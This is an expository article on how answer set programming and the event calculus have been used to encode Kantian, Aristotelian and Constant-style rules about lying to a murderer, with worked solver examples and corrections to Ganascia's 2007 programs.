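# Answer set programming and event calculus encodings of Kantian and rival ethical rules

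## The dispute over lying to a murderer and the logic used to encode it

Answer set programming (ASP) expresses a problem as logical rules, and a program called a solver finds every set of statements that satisfies the rules and is supported by them. Since 2007, researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to enable machines to make moral decisions, have applied ASP to moral philosophy. They write a theory such as Kant's as a program, add the facts of a dilemma, and use the solver to compute what the theory permits. When the order of events matters, they add the event calculus, a set of axioms about which facts hold at which times.

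The standard test case for these encodings is two centuries older than the method. A murderer hunting a householder's friend asks whether the friend is in the house, and the householder must decide whether to lie. Ganascia (2007) applied three ethical systems to this case in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) examined the version in Sartre's story *The Wall* in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*.

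### Constant's charge and Kant's reply

The case did not begin with Kant or with his critic Benjamin Constant. In the introduction to his book on the dispute, Timmermann (2025) traces it to Augustine, who told of a bishop named Firmus. Imperial messengers demanded a man whom Firmus was hiding, and he answered, even under torture, that he could neither lie nor betray him. By the 1790s philosophers used the example much as they now use the trolley problem, a comparison Timmermann draws in a shorter piece, *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025). (Neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door.)

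Constant, a political writer, took up the example in *Des réactions politiques*. Some sources date the pamphlet to 1796, but its preface is dated Germinal of year V, the spring of 1797. Constant wrote that a "German philosopher" had gone so far as to call it a crime to lie to the murderers. He argues that the duty to tell the truth would destroy society if taken alone, but that rejecting it would also destroy society, because the foundations of morality would go with it. When a principle that we know to be true seems impossible to apply, he argues, we lack an intermediate principle that connects it to the case. His model is the political principle that laws bind only those who helped to make them, which applies directly in a tiny community and through elected representatives in a large one.

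For lying, he finds the link in the idea of duty. He argues that one person's duty corresponds to another's right, so where there are no rights there are no duties. A person therefore owes the truth only to those who have a right to it, and "no man has a right to a truth that injures others".

In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant accepted the charge and defended the position, although Timmermann finds that he had never published it before. Kant first narrows the case to a householder who cannot avoid answering yes or no. This rules out silence and Augustine's advice to reply that one knows where the man is but will never point him out. He then asks whether the householder has a right, or even an obligation, to be untruthful if a lie would prevent a crime, and answers no to both.

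Kant thinks the phrase "a right to the truth" has no meaning. Whether a statement is true does not depend on anyone's will, so one person cannot grant or refuse truth to another. Speakers do control whether they say what they believe, and they owe this truthfulness to everyone. A lie is an intentionally false declaration to another person. Jurists added that it must harm somebody, but Kant drops this condition because he thinks a lie always wrongs mankind. A liar does what he can to make people stop believing declarations, and all rights founded on contracts then lose their force.

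Timmermann judges this argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" and notes that Kant borrowed it from the theologian Johann David Michaelis, who published it in 1750. The argument belongs to Kant's philosophy of law, while in his ethics of the 1790s Kant bases the duty not to lie on what speakers owe to themselves. Both grounds rule out lying to the murderer, so a program that returns this verdict may have encoded either one or neither.

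Kant's oddest claim is that liars must answer for the consequences of a lie, even before a civil court and however unforeseen they were, while people who tell the truth answer for none. Suppose the householder honestly says that his friend is at home. The friend may have slipped out unnoticed, so that the murderer misses him, or neighbours may seize the murderer while he searches the rooms. If the honest answer instead leads the murderer to his victim, Kant regards the harm as an accident, because the householder was not free to say anything else. But if the householder lies that his friend is out, and the friend really has slipped out, the murderer may meet him in the street and kill him. Kant holds that one may then justly accuse the householder of causing the death.

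The asymmetry depends entirely on the last step, which presupposes the conclusion. Truth-tellers escape blame only if they had an unconditional duty to speak truthfully, so a reader who sides with Constant about the duty has no reason to accept Kant's division of the blame. The example still shows that a speaker can lie and, by mistake, say what is true, so a faithful encoding must represent the householder's beliefs separately from the facts.

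Kant and Constant are closer on exceptions than they seem. Kant accepts intermediate principles that only define more closely how a principle applies. He rejects any that contain exceptions, because exceptions would destroy the universality that makes something a principle. For Kant, a man who is asked whether he means to speak truthfully and first wants to consider possible exceptions is already a potential liar. But Constant does not admit to making an exception either. He believes he has defined the principle exactly and left nothing arbitrary in it. Icard and colleagues nevertheless read him as holding that honesty is a duty with principled exceptions, a view they call principialism and contrast with Kant's deontologism.

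### Facts, rules and two ways of saying "not"

A logic program is a list of rules. Each rule has a conclusion, called its head, to the left of an arrow and conditions, called its body, to the right.

```
asked.
truth ← asked.
```

The first line is a fact because it has no conditions. The second line means that if someone has asked, the householder tells the truth. Rules may contain variables, and a rule about any person X stands for one copy of the rule per person in the program.

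A condition can be negated in two ways. Negation as failure, written `not p`, holds when the program cannot derive `p`. Classical negation, written `¬p`, holds only when the program derives `¬p`. Gomez Alvarez illustrates the difference with a railway crossing in the lecture slides *Problem Solving and Search in Artificial Intelligence*. Given only the rule `cross ← not train`, a solver concludes `cross` because it cannot derive `train`. Given only `cross ← ¬train`, it does not conclude `cross`, because the program does not establish that there is no train. Adding the fact `¬train` allows the solver to derive `cross`.

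A programmer can also add the rule `¬train ← not train`, which makes `train` false whenever the program neither states nor derives it. This is the closed-world assumption applied to one statement. Crossing then follows again, even though no one has checked the track. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added classical negation to logic programs so that programmers could represent incomplete information directly and would not have to treat everything unproven as false.

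### Computing an answer set by hand

When a program contains `not`, some conclusions can depend on others not being derivable, so it is not obvious what the program implies. In *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), Gelfond and Lifschitz defined what such programs imply using a guess-and-check procedure.

1. Guess a set S of statements.
2. Delete every rule that has a condition `not p` where p is in S.
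3. In the rules that remain, strike out all the `not` conditions. The result is the reduct.
4. Start from the facts of the reduct and apply its rules until nothing new appears. If the outcome is exactly S, then S is an answer set, or stable model.

S must contain everything that follows from the simplified rules and nothing else, so every statement in S must be supported by a rule. Gelfond and Lifschitz compared such a set to the beliefs a rational agent might hold with the program as premises.

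The following program encodes "tell the truth when asked, unless there is an exception", and counts a murderer's question as an exception.

```
asked.
truth ← asked, not exception.
exception ← murderer.
```

The program's one negative condition is `not exception`, so the reduct depends only on whether the guess S contains `exception`. That leaves two reducts to check. Adding the fact `murderer` gives a second program, which also has two reducts.

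| Fact `murderer` | Guess | Reduct | What follows from the reduct | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | no exception | asked. truth ← asked. exception ← murderer. | {asked, truth} | yes |
| absent | exception | asked. exception ← murderer. | {asked} | no: nothing supports the exception |
| present | no exception | asked. murderer. truth ← asked. exception ← murderer. | {asked, murderer, truth, exception} | no: the exception follows after all |
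| present | exception | asked. murderer. exception ← murderer. | {asked, murderer, exception} | yes |

Without the murderer, the program has one answer set, which contains `truth`. Adding the murderer as a new fact, with the rules unchanged, gives one answer set without `truth`. This cannot happen in classical logic, where extra premises never remove a consequence. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, and they call a rule like the program's second line a defeasible rule, or default.

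The last answer set does not contain a lie, because the exception removes the requirement to tell the truth without adding a requirement to lie. Kant asked first whether the householder may be untruthful and then, as a separate question, whether he must be. To make lying obligatory, the programmer has to add another rule, such as `lie ← asked, exception`.

The encoder must also choose a default for cases where the program has no information about the person asking. Constant wrote that truth is a duty only towards those with a right to it, which translates literally as `truth ← asked, right_to_truth`. This rule yields no duty towards a stranger, whereas the rule with `not exception` yields one. The two rules agree about known murderers and about people known to have a right to the truth. Constant's few sentences do not settle which rule he would have accepted.

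### Two answer sets, or none

Not every program has exactly one answer set. Provetti, in *A primer on Answer Set Programming*, gives this pair of rules:

```
happy ← not sad.
sad ← not happy.
```

Guessing {happy} removes the second rule and reduces the first to the fact `happy`, which matches the guess, so {happy} is an answer set. By symmetry, so is {sad}. The empty set fails because both rules become facts and yield both statements. {happy, sad} fails because both rules are removed and neither statement can be derived. The program therefore has exactly two answer sets. If we add rules saying that happy people drink and sad people drink, both answer sets contain `drinks`. Provetti counts a statement as a consequence of the program only when every answer set contains it, so the program implies `drinks` but leaves `happy` undecided.

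The shortest program with no answer set is `p ← not p`. A guess without p fails because the reduct then yields p, and a guess with p fails because the rule is removed and nothing yields p.

In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz defined their semantics only for programs with exactly one stable model, which excluded both kinds of program. Answer set programming later made use of multiple stable models. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi explain in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) that the program describes a problem and its answer sets are the possible solutions.

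Two further kinds of rule make this practical. A choice rule opens alternatives. In the notation of *Generalisation Through Negation and Predicate Invention* (2023), numbers on either side of a list set the minimum and maximum to pick from it:

```
asked.
1 {truth, lie} 1 ← asked.
```

This program has the answer sets {asked, truth} and {asked, lie}. The 1 on the left encodes Kant's stipulation that the householder must answer. Replacing it with 0 adds a third answer set, {asked}, in which the householder keeps silent.

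A constraint is a rule with no head. It removes every answer set that meets its conditions, so adding `← lie` to the choice program leaves only {asked, truth}, and adding `← truth` as well leaves none. *DES* notes that constraints can eliminate answer sets but cannot introduce new ones. A program that consists of the fact `asked` and the constraint `← not truth` has no answer set, because the constraint removes any answer set without `truth` and no rule derives `truth`.

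Ordinary rules can act as constraints. The rules `a ← not b` and `b ← not a` together have two answer sets, {a} and {b}. When `f ← not f, a` is added, it behaves like `p ← not p` wherever a holds and so eliminates {a}. Provetti reports {b} as the only remaining answer set.

Some of the ethical programs also use a disjunction in the head of a rule. The fact `a` and the rule `b or c ← a` together have two answer sets, {a, b} and {a, c}. The set {a, b, c} is not an answer set because answer sets must be minimal, and either b or c could be removed from it.

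The same procedure handles classical negation if one treats ¬p as another statement. When a program derives both p and ¬p, Gomez Alvarez assigns it a single inconsistent set that contains every statement and its negation, while *Fages' Theorem and Answer Set Programming* admits only consistent sets, so the program has no answer set.

### How facts persist: the event calculus

The householder answers before the search, and the search comes before the killing, but nothing so far represents this order. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, can represent it. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2026) explains the event calculus through three notions: events, which may occur; timepoints, at which they occur; and fluents, which are properties of the world that can change.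 In the paper's simplest example, the only fluent is a light being on, and one event turns the light on while another turns it off.

With whole numbers for times, and rules close to those of Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, the example looks like this:

```
initiates(switch_on, light).
terminates(switch_off, light).
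happens(switch_on, 1).
happens(switch_off, 3).

holds(F, T+1) ← happens(E, T), initiates(E, F).
clipped(F, T) ← happens(E, T), terminates(E, F).
holds(F, T+1) ← holds(F, T), not clipped(F, T).
```

Someone switches the light on at time 1, so by the first general rule it is on at time 2. By the last rule, a fluent that holds now also holds at the next moment unless an event clips it, or ends it. Nothing in the program yields a clipping at time 2, so the light is still on at time 3. Someone then switches it off at time 3, so `clipped(light, 3)` follows and the last rule does not yield `holds(light, 4)`. No other rule does either, so the light is off at time 4.

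Persistence is thus another defeasible rule, with clipping as its exception. If a witness reports that someone also pressed the off switch at time 2, the programmer adds that fact and the conclusion about time 3 disappears, just as adding the murderer removed `truth`. Without the rule, the programmer would have to list, for every event, everything it leaves unchanged. *HySTER* (2021), a system for reasoning about events, uses the same rule under its usual name, the law of inertia.

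Versions of the event calculus in first-order logic need an additional technique, circumscription, to rule out events that the scenario doesn't describe, as *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) explains. ASP rules them out with negation as failure. This is convenient, but the solver treats any event that the programmer forgets to list as not having occurred.

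Representing time in whole numbers is also a choice. Vašíček and colleagues use continuous time, where a rule that fires as soon as a condition holds can make the solver run forever. In one of their examples, a bank charges a single fee once a balance falls below a minimum. The balance is too low at every instant after the withdrawal, but there is no first such instant, so the solver keeps searching for an earlier one. Berreby and colleagues chose discrete time for simplicity and to make causes easier to study. They also needed it, or something like it, because their trolley program relies on automatic events, which occur whenever their preconditions hold.

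### Why moral rules seemed to suit this logic

Ganascia started from a dispute in moral philosophy between generalists, who hold that ethics rests on principles valid everywhere, and particularists, who reply that such principles fail in actual cases. He illustrates the particularist objection with a modern version of Constant's example, in which a friend is hiding from the Gestapo in occupied France. Default rules seemed to reconcile the two positions, because a program can keep a general prohibition of lying and still recommend a lie where the truth would violate another duty. He used ASP partly because it had efficient solvers, which let him run his theories as well as write them down. Most solvers for earlier nonmonotonic logics were very slow.

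Later authors gave much the same reason. Berreby and colleagues compare judging a theft to judging whether a bird can fly. We conclude that a bird can fly until we learn that it is a penguin, and we condemn a theft until we learn of extenuating circumstances or a lack of alternatives. Dyoub and colleagues chose ASP because ethical rules "are said to be default rules", and Icard and colleagues call it well suited to default norms and their exceptions.

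Treating ethical rules as defaults, however, takes one side in the dispute that the programs are meant to model. Constant's view, at least as Icard and colleagues read it, translates into the logic almost word for word. Kant held that the duty of truthfulness has no exceptions, so encoding his ban on lying requires no defaults, and the constraint `← lie` would be enough. Such a program would give Kant's verdict without his reasons. Ganascia wanted to include the reasons, so he encoded a test on maxims, the rules on which people act, and used the solver to determine whether a maxim of lying could pass.

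## Kant's ban on lying encoded as a condition of trust

The Kantian program in Ganascia's 2007 conference paper lets the householder choose a maxim, gives the same maxim to everyone else, and checks whether anyone in the resulting society could still be trusted. If nobody could, the solver should reject the maxim. The program has no explicit rule against lying. One line of the check is reversed in the paper, however, so the program as printed recommends the lie.

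### From one person's maxim to everyone's

The program calls the householder "I". Ganascia writes the maxim of answering the question with a lie as `maxim_will("I", question("I"), tell("I", lie))`. Shortened to `maxim(i, lie)`, the opening rules are these:

```
maxim(i, truth) or ¬maxim(i, truth).
maxim(i, lie) or ¬maxim(i, lie).
← maxim(i, truth), maxim(i, lie).
```

The two disjunctions leave open whether "I" adopt each maxim, which allows four combinations. The constraint removes the combination with both maxims. Kant's householder has to answer, so a constraint from earlier in the paper removes every answer set in which "I" do not respond to the question. Since agents in this program act only on maxims they have, this also removes the combination with neither maxim, and "I" must adopt either truth or lying.

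The next rule carries out the universalization:

```
maxim(P, S) ← person(P), maxim(i, S).
```

Every person P has whatever maxim "I" adopt. In the paper, this rule uses the name `maxim_of_will`, while the rules around it use `maxim_will`. A solver treats the two names as unrelated, so Peter and Paul would never receive the maxim and the test would examine only the householder. The version above uses a single name throughout.

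The last four rules concern trust:

```
untrust(P) ← maxim(P, lie).
trust(P) ← person(P), not untrust(P).
ideal_world ← person(P), not trust(P).
← not ideal_world.
```

Anyone with a maxim of lying is untrustworthy. Anyone whom the program cannot show to be untrustworthy counts as trusted. The final constraint removes every answer set without an ideal world, which Ganascia describes as a society where one may trust at least one person. (The condition `person(P)` is an addition that limits P to the people in the example.)

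### Three people and two maxims

Suppose the only people are "I", Peter and Paul, and "I" adopt the maxim of telling the truth. Peter and Paul then have it too. Nobody has a maxim of lying, so the solver derives `trust` for all three. The third trust rule yields `ideal_world` only if somebody is not trusted, so it does not apply here, and the constraint removes this answer set.

If "I" adopt the maxim of lying, all three people have it, all three are untrustworthy, and the solver derives `trust` for nobody. One untrustworthy person is enough to yield `ideal_world`, so the solver keeps this answer set. The printed program therefore permits only lying, whereas Ganascia reports that it requires telling the truth.

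The same faulty line appears twice in the paper. Ganascia says he ran all his programs on the smodels solver, so the code he ran presumably differed from the code he printed. *Rightful Machines* (Wright 2018) reproduces the Kantian rules from Ganascia's 2007 journal version. Those rules stop at `trust(P)` and include no ideal world, so they neither repeat nor correct the error.

Removing one word repairs the program:

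```
ideal_world ← trust(P).
```

An ideal world now requires at least one trusted person, which matches the prose description. This constraint keeps the truth maxim, which gives three trusted people, and removes the lie maxim, which gives none.

The programmer could also get Kant's verdict with a stricter repair that keeps `not trust(P)`, counts any world where it holds as bad, and forbids bad worlds. That would require everyone to be trusted, but another case in the paper shows that Ganascia did not intend this. He adds a rule that Peter lies if the truth would lead to a murder, and says the only result is that "I" cannot trust Peter but can still trust others. For the rule to apply, the programmer must also state that Peter's truthful answer would lead to a murder, since the original program states this only about "I". The three versions then compare as follows.

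| Case | Trusted people | Printed rule: someone is distrusted | Repair: someone is trusted | Stricter repair: everyone is trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" adopt truth | all three | removed | kept | kept |
| "I" adopt lying | none | kept | removed | removed |
| "I" adopt truth, Peter lies | "I" and Paul | kept | kept | removed |

Only the one-word repair gives the reported result in all three cases. Under the rule as printed, telling the truth is permissible only if somebody else is a liar.

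Peter's case has a further complication. He receives the truth maxim from "I" and the lie maxim from his own rule, and the constraint against holding both covers only "I". The journal version avoids this by changing the universalization rule, which in the shortened notation becomes:

```
maxim(P, S) ← maxim(i, S), not maxim(P, SS), S ≠ SS.
```

People now receive the householder's maxim unless they already have a different one. Peter therefore has only his own lie, but universalization becomes a default. Suppose that Paul has his own maxim of telling the truth and the householder ("I") adopts lying. Paul does not receive the lie maxim and remains trustworthy. If one trusted person is enough, the householder's lie passes the test because of Paul. Kant asks what would happen if everyone adopted the maxim, so the simpler rule in the conference paper is closer to his test.

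### Where the verdict comes from

Without the constraint `← not ideal_world`, both maxims survive, so the verdict depends on a stipulated need for trust. As Ganascia says, the Kantian system does not rank actions as better or worse, but it does contain one valued state of affairs, which the programmer chose. Wright objects that this renders Kant "improperly in consequentialist terms" and that the answer sets merely reflect choices made during the encoding. The second objection is right about the constraint, but the first needs a qualification, because the program does not weigh results against each other. The program still includes the fact that telling the truth leads to a murder, but no Kantian rule about "I" has that fact as a condition. Deleting the murder would therefore change nothing, which is consistent with Kant's view.

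The test is also narrower than a general test of maxims. Only lying leads to distrust, so any other maxim leaves everyone trusted. Wright notes in passing that even answer sets with a maxim of murder contain no lack of trust.

In the conference version, negation as failure makes people trustworthy by default and removes worlds that cannot be shown to be ideal, but it creates no exception to the duty of truthfulness. A secret liar counts as trusted because the program contains no statement of his maxim. Ganascia accepts that he may be misled if he does not know that someone is lying.

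The program combines two of Kant's arguments. The universalization test comes from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant's main example is a false promise to repay a loan, and the maxim is supposed to defeat itself when universalized. The constraint that protects trust in society is closer to the argument about declarations and contracts in his 1797 essay on lying. As a contributor to AskPhilosophers points out, that essay makes very little use of the universalization test.

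### How a maxim defeats itself

*Kantian Maxims and Lying* (Pruss, 2000) describes two ways a maxim can fail Kant's test. If we cannot conceive of the maxim as a universal law, it involves a contradiction in conception, and acting on it violates a perfect duty. If we can conceive of it as a universal law but cannot will it, it involves a contradiction in the will, and acting on it violates an imperfect duty. Philosophers disagree about what "contradiction" means here. On the practical reading, which Christine Korsgaard defends and Pruss adopts, a maxim contradicts itself if everyone acting on it would stop the action from achieving its purpose.

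This requires a purpose, and Ganascia's maxims have none beyond answering the question. The program does not represent the householder's aim of misleading the murderer and saving the friend. The solver can find a conflict between universal lying and the required ideal world, but not between the lie and that aim.

A logic that does include purposes appeared in 2026. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, writes a maxim M as For(φ₁, φ₂), meaning that an agent does φ₁ in order to achieve φ₂. The universal law UL(M) says that everyone who wills the purpose performs the action. A contradiction in conception occurs when an agent *a* who wills both M and UL(M) is committed to

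Wills(*a*, Causes(φ₁, φ₂)) ∧ Wills(*a*, ¬Causes(φ₁, φ₂)).

In other words, the agent wills a world where the action both is and is not a means to the purpose. In the main example, Karli considers making her friend Jan a false promise to repay money that she needs for travel. Olson supplies three facts by hand:

1. Somebody else wants travel money too.
2. A promise to repay brings in the money only if the other person believes it.
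3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Under the universal law, the other person who wants money makes a false promise. The third fact implies that nobody then believes promises, and the second implies that Karli's promise will not get her the money. But when she acts on her maxim, she takes the promise to be a means of getting it. The proof never assumes that trust is valuable, so it represents Kant's reasoning better than a constraint requiring trust.

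The third fact in Olson's example is too strong, though. It implies that Karli's own false promise is enough to make nobody believe her, even if no one else copies her. The contradiction therefore arises from her maxim alone, without universalization. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that the quantifiers "all" and "some" cannot express this. In the repaired program, one honest person is instead enough to preserve the necessary trust.

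Olson's other kind of contradiction, the contradiction in the will, is closer to what the ASP program does. In another example, Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, so that she has time for leisure. If everyone followed it, nobody would give her the help she needs to stay alive, and she must be alive to will anything. Someone could similarly argue that every agent has to will a world with trust, which would make the ideal-world constraint a contradiction in the will. But such contradictions yield only imperfect duties, such as helping sometimes and to some extent, and Kant's ban on lying is stricter than that.

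Both programs also treat the step from universal lying to lost trust as simple. Sesardić (2020), in *Kant Can't Get No . . . Contradiction*, divides Kant's argument about promises into stages and finds a gap at each. People who adopt the maxim make false promises only when it suits them, so many promises would remain sincere. If a fifth of promises were false and nobody could tell which, it would still be reasonable to rely on a promise, since it would have a 0.8 probability of being sincere. Even if promises became unreliable, not everyone would realize it, and a lender who trusted nobody could still use the courts. Ganascia's rule `untrust(P) ← maxim(P, lie)` skips these stages and makes anyone with a maxim of lying untrustworthy to everyone, however rarely they have occasion to lie.

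### Lying only to murderers

In the Kantian program, `tell` has a speaker but no addressee. Ganascia omitted the addressee because he thinks Kant treats speech as a public act, while Constant treats it as communication between particular people. As a result, "I" can adopt only a policy of lying to everyone or to no one, though the householder's actual maxim is presumably narrower than lying to everyone.

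Adding the kind of listener as a further argument allows the program to test that maxim:

```
kind(murderer).   kind(other).
maxim(i, murderer, lie).
maxim(i, other, truth).

maxim(P, K, S) ← person(P), maxim(i, K, S).
untrust(P, K) ← maxim(P, K, lie).
trust(P, K) ← person(P), kind(K), not untrust(P, K).
ideal_world ← trust(P, K).
← not ideal_world.
```

Here `trust(P, K)` means that listeners of kind K can trust P. With the same three people, the solver derives that murderers can trust none of them and other listeners can trust all three. There is an ideal world, so the maxim passes, which means that everyone could tell the lie that saves the friend.

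The result changes if the maxims depend on the kind of listener but trust does not. The distrust rule becomes `untrust(P) ← maxim(P, K, lie)`, so a person who would lie to even one kind of listener is untrustworthy to all. All three people are then untrustworthy, and the constraint rejects the maxim. The absolute ban therefore depends on a decision about trust that universalization does not settle.

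A Kantian can defend the stricter rule with the 1797 essay's claim that every lie, whoever hears it, weakens trust in declarations in general. Lies told only to murderers seem unlikely to do this, because someone who knows that her neighbours lie only to murderers has no reason to doubt what they tell her.

Nineteen years later, Ganascia and three colleagues included the addressee but dropped the test of whether everyone could adopt a maxim. In the program by Icard and colleagues, every utterance has a speaker and an addressee, but the ban on lying does not depend on the addressee. Speakers violate the ban whenever they assert something they do not believe. Because the ban is a maxim written in by hand rather than derived, narrower maxims cannot overturn Kant's verdict.

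The practical reading offers a better reply, because it concerns the purpose of the lie. A lie to a murderer works only if the murderer believes it. The two `ideal_world` rules can be replaced by rules about belief:

```
believes(K) ← trust(P, K), P ≠ i.
← maxim(i, K, lie), not believes(K).
```

Under the first rule, listeners of a given kind believe an answer if they can trust someone other than the householder. The second removes maxims of lying to people who would not believe the lie. When everyone lies to murderers, murderers can trust neither Peter nor Paul, so they believe nobody and the solver rejects the maxim. Without the universalization rule, Peter and Paul are trustworthy by default, the murderer believes the householder, and the maxim survives. The rejection now depends on universalization, not on a requirement that society contain trust. The programmer still has to supply the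 rule about when people believe an answer.

Korsgaard (1986), in *The right to lie*, nevertheless argued that the lie can pass Kant's universal law test. She assumed that the murderer conceals his purpose and thinks the householder does not know it, so he expects the truth even if everyone lies to murderers. The program would then divide listeners into people the householder suspects and people she does not. The murderer thinks he is in the second group, whose members hear the truth, so he believes the lie. Korsgaard thinks that Kant's other formulations, including his rule against using people merely as means, still forbid it.

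Pruss replies that she has tested the wrong maxim. He argues that the householder's maxim is "lie to murderers", not "lie to people you think are murderers", just as someone who values learning from the wise wants to learn from people who are wise, not merely from people they take to be wise. If "lie to murderers" were a universal law, a murderer could infer that he would be told a lie, even if he were disguised.

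This reply requires imagining a strange world in which people lie even to murderers they have not recognized. Pruss accepts this and explains it by reading Kant's "universal law" as a law of nature. People in the imagined world only have to do what the maxim describes; they need not be acting on it. Readers who find that too artificial have reason to prefer Korsgaard's version, but her argument does not help in Ganascia's Gestapo example if the officers are open about why they are looking for the friend.

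Kantians also worry about narrow maxims, because any action passes the test if it is described specifically enough. Pruss's example is a maxim to murder noisy piano players of an exact height and weight who trained as accountants, which might apply to a single neighbour. He answers that such details are irrelevant to the reasons for the killing and so cannot belong to a sane person's maxim. Olson leaves the circumstances of an action out of maxims partly to prevent this kind of tailoring. But the condition "only to murderers" is the householder's reason for lying, so a test that excludes it would not test her maxim.

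### Trust as a requirement for any ethical system

Ganascia also proposes using the trust rules to test whole systems of maxims instead of one maxim at a time. A programmer could write any system of maxims, with defaults and exceptions, and accept it if it is consistent with the requirement that "I" can always trust someone. He hopes this would generalize Kant's project and make it more open to different cultures. He also suggests requiring that every situation allow at least one decision that obeys the rules. The printed version of the proposal repeats the faulty line and needs the same repair.

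He suggests requiring local stratification to guarantee that a decision exists. A program is locally stratified if its statements can be ranked so that no statement depends on the failure to derive another of the same or a higher rank. The pair `happy ← not sad` and `sad ← not happy` violates this condition because each depends on the failure to derive the other. A locally stratified program without constraints or classical negation has exactly one answer set.

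This does not guarantee trust. Without the final constraint, the program consisting of the single fact `maxim(i, lie)`, the universalization rule and the repaired trust rules is locally stratified, with `untrust` ranked below `trust` and `trust` below `ideal_world`. It has one answer set, in which everyone lies and nobody is trusted. Adding the constraint leaves no answer set. The programmer therefore has to check for trust separately, even if the maxims always yield a decision.

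The amount of trust also needs specifying. Ganascia writes that people should be able to trust "almost anyone", but his rule asks for only one trusted person. A society of a thousand people with 999 known liars would pass. ASP can set a higher threshold by counting:

```
ideal_world ← 2 {trust(i), trust(peter), trust(paul)}.
```

This version requires two trusted people out of three. It still accepts the case where only Peter lies but rejects the case where Paul lies too. Kant specifies no threshold, so the programmer would have to choose one.

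## Aristotle's ranking and Constant's exceptions

In Ganascia's 2007 paper, the murder that follows from a truthful answer does not affect the Kantian program's verdict, but it does affect the verdicts of the other two programs. The Aristotelian program ranks acts by their worst consequences. Constant's program keeps a general duty to tell the truth but makes an exception for people who do not deserve the truth.

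### Ranking acts by their worst consequence

Ganascia's Aristotelian agent considers all the available acts and chooses the least unjust. To do this, the agent needs causal knowledge and values. The predicate `consequence(A, C)` means that C follows from A, and `worse(A, B)` means that A is worse than B. Ganascia does not defend any particular values. He assumes that the programmer has already taken them from some system, such as utilitarianism or a religion. In shortened notation, the murderer's question looks like this:

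```
consequence(A, A).
consequence(truth(i), murder).

worse(lie(P), A) ← not better(lie(P), A).
worse(murder, A) ← not better(murder, A).
better(A, A).
```

Every act is one of its own consequences, so a lie can be bad even if it has no other consequences. The two `worse` rules make lies and murder worse than anything else, unless a `better` fact blocks the comparison. The last line stops an act from being worse than itself. No fact compares lying with murder, so the solver derives both `worse(lie(i), murder)` and `worse(murder, lie(i))`. No rule forbids this, although it makes little sense as a ranking.

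The next two rules find the worst consequence of each act:

```
not_worst(A, C) ← consequence(A, C), consequence(A, D),
                  worse(D, C), not worse(C, D).
worst(A, C) ← consequence(A, C), not not_worst(A, C).
```

The truthful answer has two consequences, itself and the murder. Murder is worse than telling the truth and the reverse does not hold, so murder is the worst consequence. The lie's only consequence is itself.

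The program then uses these results to judge acts:

```
just(A) ← worst(A, C), worst(B, D), worse(D, C), not unjust(A).
unjust(A) ← worst(A, C), worst(B, D), worse(C, D), not just(A).

act(A) ← answers(A), not unjust(A).
← act(A), act(B), A ≠ B.
answered ← act(A).
← not answered.
```

An act can be just if another act's worst consequence is worse than its own, and unjust if another act's worst consequence is less bad. When both conditions hold, each rule applies only if the other does not, as with the rules for `happy` and `sad`. The last four lines make "I" give exactly one of the two answers, which must not be unjust.

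### How the tie arises

The truthful answer leads to murder, and the lie is worse than murder, so the truth can be just. Murder is also worse than the lie, so the truth can be unjust. The same two rankings apply to the lie in reverse. The rules therefore simplify to two independent pairs:

```
just(truth) ← not unjust(truth).
unjust(truth) ← not just(truth).
just(lie) ← not unjust(lie).
unjust(lie) ← not just(lie).
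```

This gives four combinations, and the constraints remove two of them.

| Truth | Lie | Answers given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| just | just | both | removed, because "I" give two answers |
| just | unjust | truth | kept |
| unjust | just | lie | kept |
| unjust | unjust | none | removed, because "I" do not answer |

Ganascia reports that half of the answer sets contain the truth and half contain the lie, which matches the table. The full program has more than two answer sets because it also labels acts other than answers, such as murder, which can be either just or unjust. These extra choices multiply the truthful and the lying answer sets equally.

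The program needs a small correction to produce this result, because the printed constraint against two answers uses the name `action` where the other rules use `act`, and so removes nothing. Without the correction, the combination in the table's first row would survive, and a third of the answer sets would have "I" both lie and tell the truth.

### Adding a preference

To break the tie, Ganascia adds one fact:

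```
better(lie(P), murder).
```

This blocks `worse(lie(i), murder)` and leaves `worse(murder, lie(i))` in place. Nothing is now worse than murder, so the solver cannot derive that the truthful answer is just and instead derives that it is unjust. This eliminates every answer set in which "I" tell the truth, and Ganascia reports that "I" lie in all the remaining ones. He concedes that the programmer has to state this preference "without any justification".

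The opposite fact, `better(murder, lie(P))`, leaves the tie in place, though it should make "I" tell the truth if the program simply followed the agent's values. The tie remains because the rules compare an answer with every act in the program, including acts that nobody could use to answer the murderer. Ganascia's example includes eating and the lies of Peter and Paul. The truth can still be unjust because murder is worse than eating, and the lie can still be just because Peter's lie is worse (by default, each person's lie is worse than everyone else's). Adding `answers(A)` and `answers(B)` to the rules for `just` and `unjust` limits the comparison to the two answers, and the opposite fact then yields the truth.

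### Constant's default and its exception

Ganascia takes Constant to hold that there are many principles, some more general than others, and that one should apply the most specific principle that fits the case. His program for Constant keeps the predicates `consequence`, `worse` and `worst` but replaces the test for injustice with principles. It also gives each answer an addressee, Q:

```
act(A) ← answers(A), principle(A).
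principle(truth(i, Q)) ← not undeserving(Q).
principle(lie(i, Q)) ← undeserving(Q).
undeserving(Q) ← worst(truth(i, Q), C), worse(C, lie(i, Q)).
```

The first principle is a default under which "I" tell Q the truth unless the solver derives that Q does not deserve it. The second requires "I" to lie if Q does not deserve the truth. The last rule defines people as undeserving of the truth if its worst consequence is worse than lying to them. The programmer gives the exception priority by writing `not undeserving(Q)` into the general principle, since the program does not measure how specific a principle is.

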